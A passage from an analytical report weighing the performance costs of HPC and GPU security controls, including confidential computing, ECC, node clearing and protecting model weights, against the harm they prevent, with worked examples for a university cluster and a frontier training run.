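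When a job loses throughput, its running time increases by a larger percentage. A run that loses 21% of its throughput takes 27% longer, and one that loses 32% takes 48% longer.

Encryption of the links between GPUs does not fully explain these delays. Hopper doesn't encrypt those links, yet Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay on Hopper as on Blackwell, roughly 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange. They suspect the delay comes from setup work in Nvidia's firmware, which they can't inspect.

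Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that training on four GPUs with trusted execution environments (TEEs) took 8.7 times as long on average as training without them, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL. Exchanging data between the GPUs in larger chunks reduced the GPT-2 XL figure to about three times.

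Lee and colleagues had no driver that supported several confidential GPUs, so they imitated the encryption with their own GPU programs. They also trained GPT-2 XL on one example at a time per GPU, which left very little computation to mask the delays. Their results explain why many small exchanges cause large delays, but they can't be used to predict the slowdown on Blackwell, whose links encrypt data at about 90% of normal bandwidth.

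The slowdown has not yet been measured for training across many machines, where data has to take the encrypted path through the processor instead of moving directly by RDMA. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted path between one B200 and its host, while Lablup's network offers each GPU 50 GB per second. If a job normally spent a tenth of its time on traffic between machines, making that traffic five times slower would lengthen the job by about 40%. This is a rough estimate, and software may recover some of the lost speed. Yin and Wang raised the rate on a B300 to 34 GB per second by running several processes at once.

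| Control | Hardware and work | Loss | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | RTX A6000, inference | 3–10% of speed, 6.25% of memory | Lin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Meltdown and Spectre fixes | Processor nodes, scientific programs | 2–3% on one node, 5–11% on several | Simakov and colleagues, 2018 |
| Confidential mode | One H100, inference | Under 10% | *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025 |
| Confidential mode, ordinary software | One B200, inference | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid, 2026 |
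| Confidential mode, patched software | One B200, inference | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) | Asad and Grunseid, 2026 |
| Confidential mode, default and changed settings | One B300, inference | 21%, then 9% | Yin and Wang, 2026 |
| Confidential mode | Eight B200s, training | 10–19% | Asad and Grunseid, 2026 |
| Confidential mode | Eight H200s or B300s, fine-tuning | 18–32% | Verma and Drean, 2026 |

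### What the sellers claim

Nvidia advertises confidential computing at 98% of normal performance, or "up to 98%" in the text below the headline. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) reports tests of one large language model on a B300 server with patched software. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average just under 4%, and the loss was 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings. These are good results, and they agree with what Asad and Grunseid measured on patched software. But they cover inference only, and a customer with unpatched software should expect much larger losses.

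Nvidia gives no figures for some of its performance claims. It wrote that customers could get "full 8-GPU performance" from Hopper's protected mode, which may only mean that they could now use all eight GPUs together. In Verma and Drean's tests of that mode, eight Hopper H200s lost 18 to 32% of their training performance. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* also offers developers of the largest models "performance comparable to unencrypted models" on the new Rubin generation.

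The outside testers aren't entirely disinterested either. Asad and Grunseid, Yin and Wang, and Verma and Drean all work for companies in the confidential computing business. They have reason to show that the overhead is low, which makes the high training overhead that Verma and Drean report more believable. They may also gain from showing that customers need expert help with the software.

Small differences between these figures mean little. Verma and Drean generally ran each test once, and Yin and Wang warn that their main figures also come from single runs. In an early test, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% performance loss when the true loss was 2%, because an earlier program had left the GPU in a bad state. They restarted the machine before every later test.

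### Clearing a node between jobs

The share of a node's time lost to sanitisation depends almost entirely on how long jobs last. If clearing a node takes time T and the average job lasts D, that share is T/(T + D). Five minutes of clearing takes up 0.35% of the node's time when jobs average 24 hours and 33% when they average 10 minutes.

| Average job | 30 seconds of clearing | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
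|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 7.7% | 25% |
| 24 hours | 0.03% | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| 30 days | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Clearing the GPU's memory may take seconds, while a full reboot with firmware checks can take many minutes.

To keep the loss below 1%, the average job has to last more than 99 times as long as the clearing, which is a little over eight hours if clearing takes five minutes. A few long jobs do not raise the average enough when most jobs are short. If a node runs one 24-hour job for every 99 ten-minute jobs, the average job lasts about 24 minutes, and five minutes of clearing after each job takes 17% of the node's time.

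Administrators can reduce the loss by clearing a node only when it passes to a different user. Six consecutive ten-minute jobs from one user then need one clearing instead of six, and the loss falls from 33% to 7.7%. This gives up little security, since users already have access to their own data. Clearing delays no work when no job is waiting, so the formula gives the loss for a cluster with a full queue.

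Switching tenants also delays the next job's useful work. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang needed 10 to 20 seconds to assign a group of GPUs to a new confidential tenant, but 287 seconds to load a large model with the standard software. A faster loader cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds. If a provider switched tenants every ten minutes, assignment and loading would take about half of the time with the standard software and less than 5% with the faster loader.

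### Costs that benchmarks miss

Idle hardware is often the largest hidden cost of security controls. Giving each user whole nodes blocks many attacks without slowing any program, so a benchmark would show no loss. But a job that needs one GPU on an eight-GPU node leaves the other seven idle.

One day of patching every three months takes machines out of service for 1.1% of the year. Some nodes also sit idle beforehand because the scheduler can't start jobs that would run into the maintenance period. Limiting jobs to one day helps fixes take effect, but long training runs then have to restart daily. If each restart takes ten minutes, the run loses 0.7% of its time.

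Performance figures rarely include staff time. According to Guo and colleagues, makers of security tools often don't know HPC systems well, so centres write their own. These tools can contain new vulnerabilities, and some organisations don't accept them. Software for confidential GPUs needs similar work. Engineers who knew where to look for the causes of performance losses wrote the patches that cut them from more than 30% to about 1%. A research group without such engineers may lose GPU time instead.

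Security controls slow researchers down, often through small delays. If 1,000 users each spend one minute a day on a second login factor, that is almost 17 hours a day, about the working time of two people. This loss is small compared with the harm from a stolen account. Confidential mode turns off Nvidia's profiling tools, so a programmer may need days to find a fault that would otherwise take an hour to find. Annoying controls can also push people to copy data to less protected machines.

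### How to decide

Guo and colleagues write that users may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow their work. Users' tolerance matters because they find ways around controls they can't stand. But tolerance is a poor measure of a control's value, since the person whose simulation runs 5% slower is often not the person whose data a break-in would expose.

Their practical advice is better. They recommend measuring the slowdown, and they recommend planning security into the first design because tools that a site adds later tend to slow the system more than those that come with its software. For example, an owner who wants encryption on the network card has to choose it when buying the network. They also advise varying the rules by type of node, which reduces the slowdown because a scanner that may annoy a few people on a login node can delay the largest jobs if it runs on every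 compute node.

For a developer trying to keep model weights from a foreign state, the acceptable slowdown depends on how much harm a theft would do. If it would wipe out the company's lead or help an adversary build weapons, a training run that takes 25% longer may be acceptable. Nvidia in effect claims that customers need not choose between security and performance. That is nearly true for inference with good software, but the training figures contradict it.

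Four questions help to settle a particular case:

1. How much does the control slow this cluster's own jobs, including the hidden costs?
2. How large is the harm, and how much less likely does the control make it?
3. Who pays for the slowdown, and who would suffer the harm?
4. Would something cheaper stop the same attack?

A simple comparison can combine the first two questions. Let V be the value of a year's computing, c the share of it that the control takes, H the cost of a successful attack, and p the amount by which the control lowers the yearly probability of such an attack. The control is worth having if c × V is less than p × H.

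The break-in at Fugaku allows a rough estimate. The machine went offline on 14 November and was still offline in early December, so it lost at least 17 days, or almost 5% of a year's computing. A control that took 1% of the machine would have to lower the yearly chance of such an outage by about 21 percentage points to save as much computing time as it used. The stolen credentials and personal data add to H and make the control easier to justify. But the obvious remedy at Fugaku, separating the public website from the management network, should take almost no computing time, which answers the fourth question.

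Nobody knows p precisely, and the public record of incidents is too incomplete to estimate it. The comparison is still useful because it shows how large p would have to be to justify the control. It also assumes that the same party bears the slowdown and the harm from an incident, which is why the third question is separate. If researchers bear the slowdown and patients would suffer from a leak, the operator will tend to choose too little protection unless a funder or a law requires more.

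### A university cluster

At a university with several hundred users, mostly short jobs and some nodes with A6000 cards, requiring a second factor at login is easy to justify. It takes no computing time, and many real attackers got in with stolen logins.

The slowdown from ECC is also acceptable on the A6000s. GPU users lose 3 to 10% of performance, but without ECC an ordinary user can more easily gain root on the node, and with a shared MUNGE key, root on one node puts everyone's files at risk. ECC doesn't stop the strongest known attack, but that attack needed days of preparation on a single card. Giving each user a whole GPU is no substitute for ECC, because an attacker doesn't need to share the GPU with anyone. If a 10% slowdown is too much for one research group, the university could give that group its own nodes without ECC, as long as those nodes hold no key that the rest of the cluster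 accepts.

With an average job of 30 minutes, a five-minute reboot after every job would take 14% of a busy cluster's time, which is too much. Clearing the GPU memory and temporary files instead stops most of the same leaks, and if that takes ten seconds, it uses about 0.6%. The university could reboot nodes only when they pass from one project to another, or at night.

Allocating whole nodes is worthwhile only for some work. A university with 100 nodes could reserve five for projects with patient records. Even if half of that capacity sat idle, the university would lose 2.5% of the cluster, far less than if it allocated whole nodes to everyone. The A6000 has no confidential mode, and a university whose users already trust its administrators has little reason to buy GPUs that have one.

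### A frontier training run

A company training one of the most capable models runs a single job on thousands of server GPUs for months. Thorough clearing adds little to this, since an hour of firmware checks is only 0.05% of a 90-day run. The checks are plainly worthwhile on rented machines, because an earlier customer may have altered the firmware. They protect against less on the company's own machines, but they take so little time that they are still worth running.

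Confidential computing is much harder to justify for the training itself. The losses measured on eight GPUs would lengthen a 90-day run by between 10 and 43 days, not counting any slowdown from traffic between machines. In a fast-moving market, the delay may hurt more than the extra spending on electricity and hardware. The benefit is also smaller for a company that trains in its own data centre, because it has no outside provider to shut out. Strictly limiting how fast data can leave the network, together with letting fewer people read the weights, protects against more of the likely thieves and hardly slows the GPUs.

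How much performance loss is acceptable also depends on the model. The Apertus team publishes its weights, so losing even 1% of performance to keep them secret would be a waste. Protecting the training text and checkpoints from tampering is still worthwhile.

The third question is difficult for a frontier developer. Nevo argues that companies protect their models too little because others bear part of the harm, and this applies fully to a control that causes weeks of delay. A government that wanted confidential training on rented clusters would probably have to require it of all competitors or help to pay for it.

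The performance loss is much easier to accept once training ends and the company starts serving the model from rented GPUs. The company now has to guard against the provider, the model runs on a few GPUs at a time, and patched software keeps the loss to a few percent for most work. Short answers are the main exception. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14% for 256-token answers and about 1% for 2,048-token answers. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the typical loss, from about 3% to 1.5%, and kept 94% of the speed.
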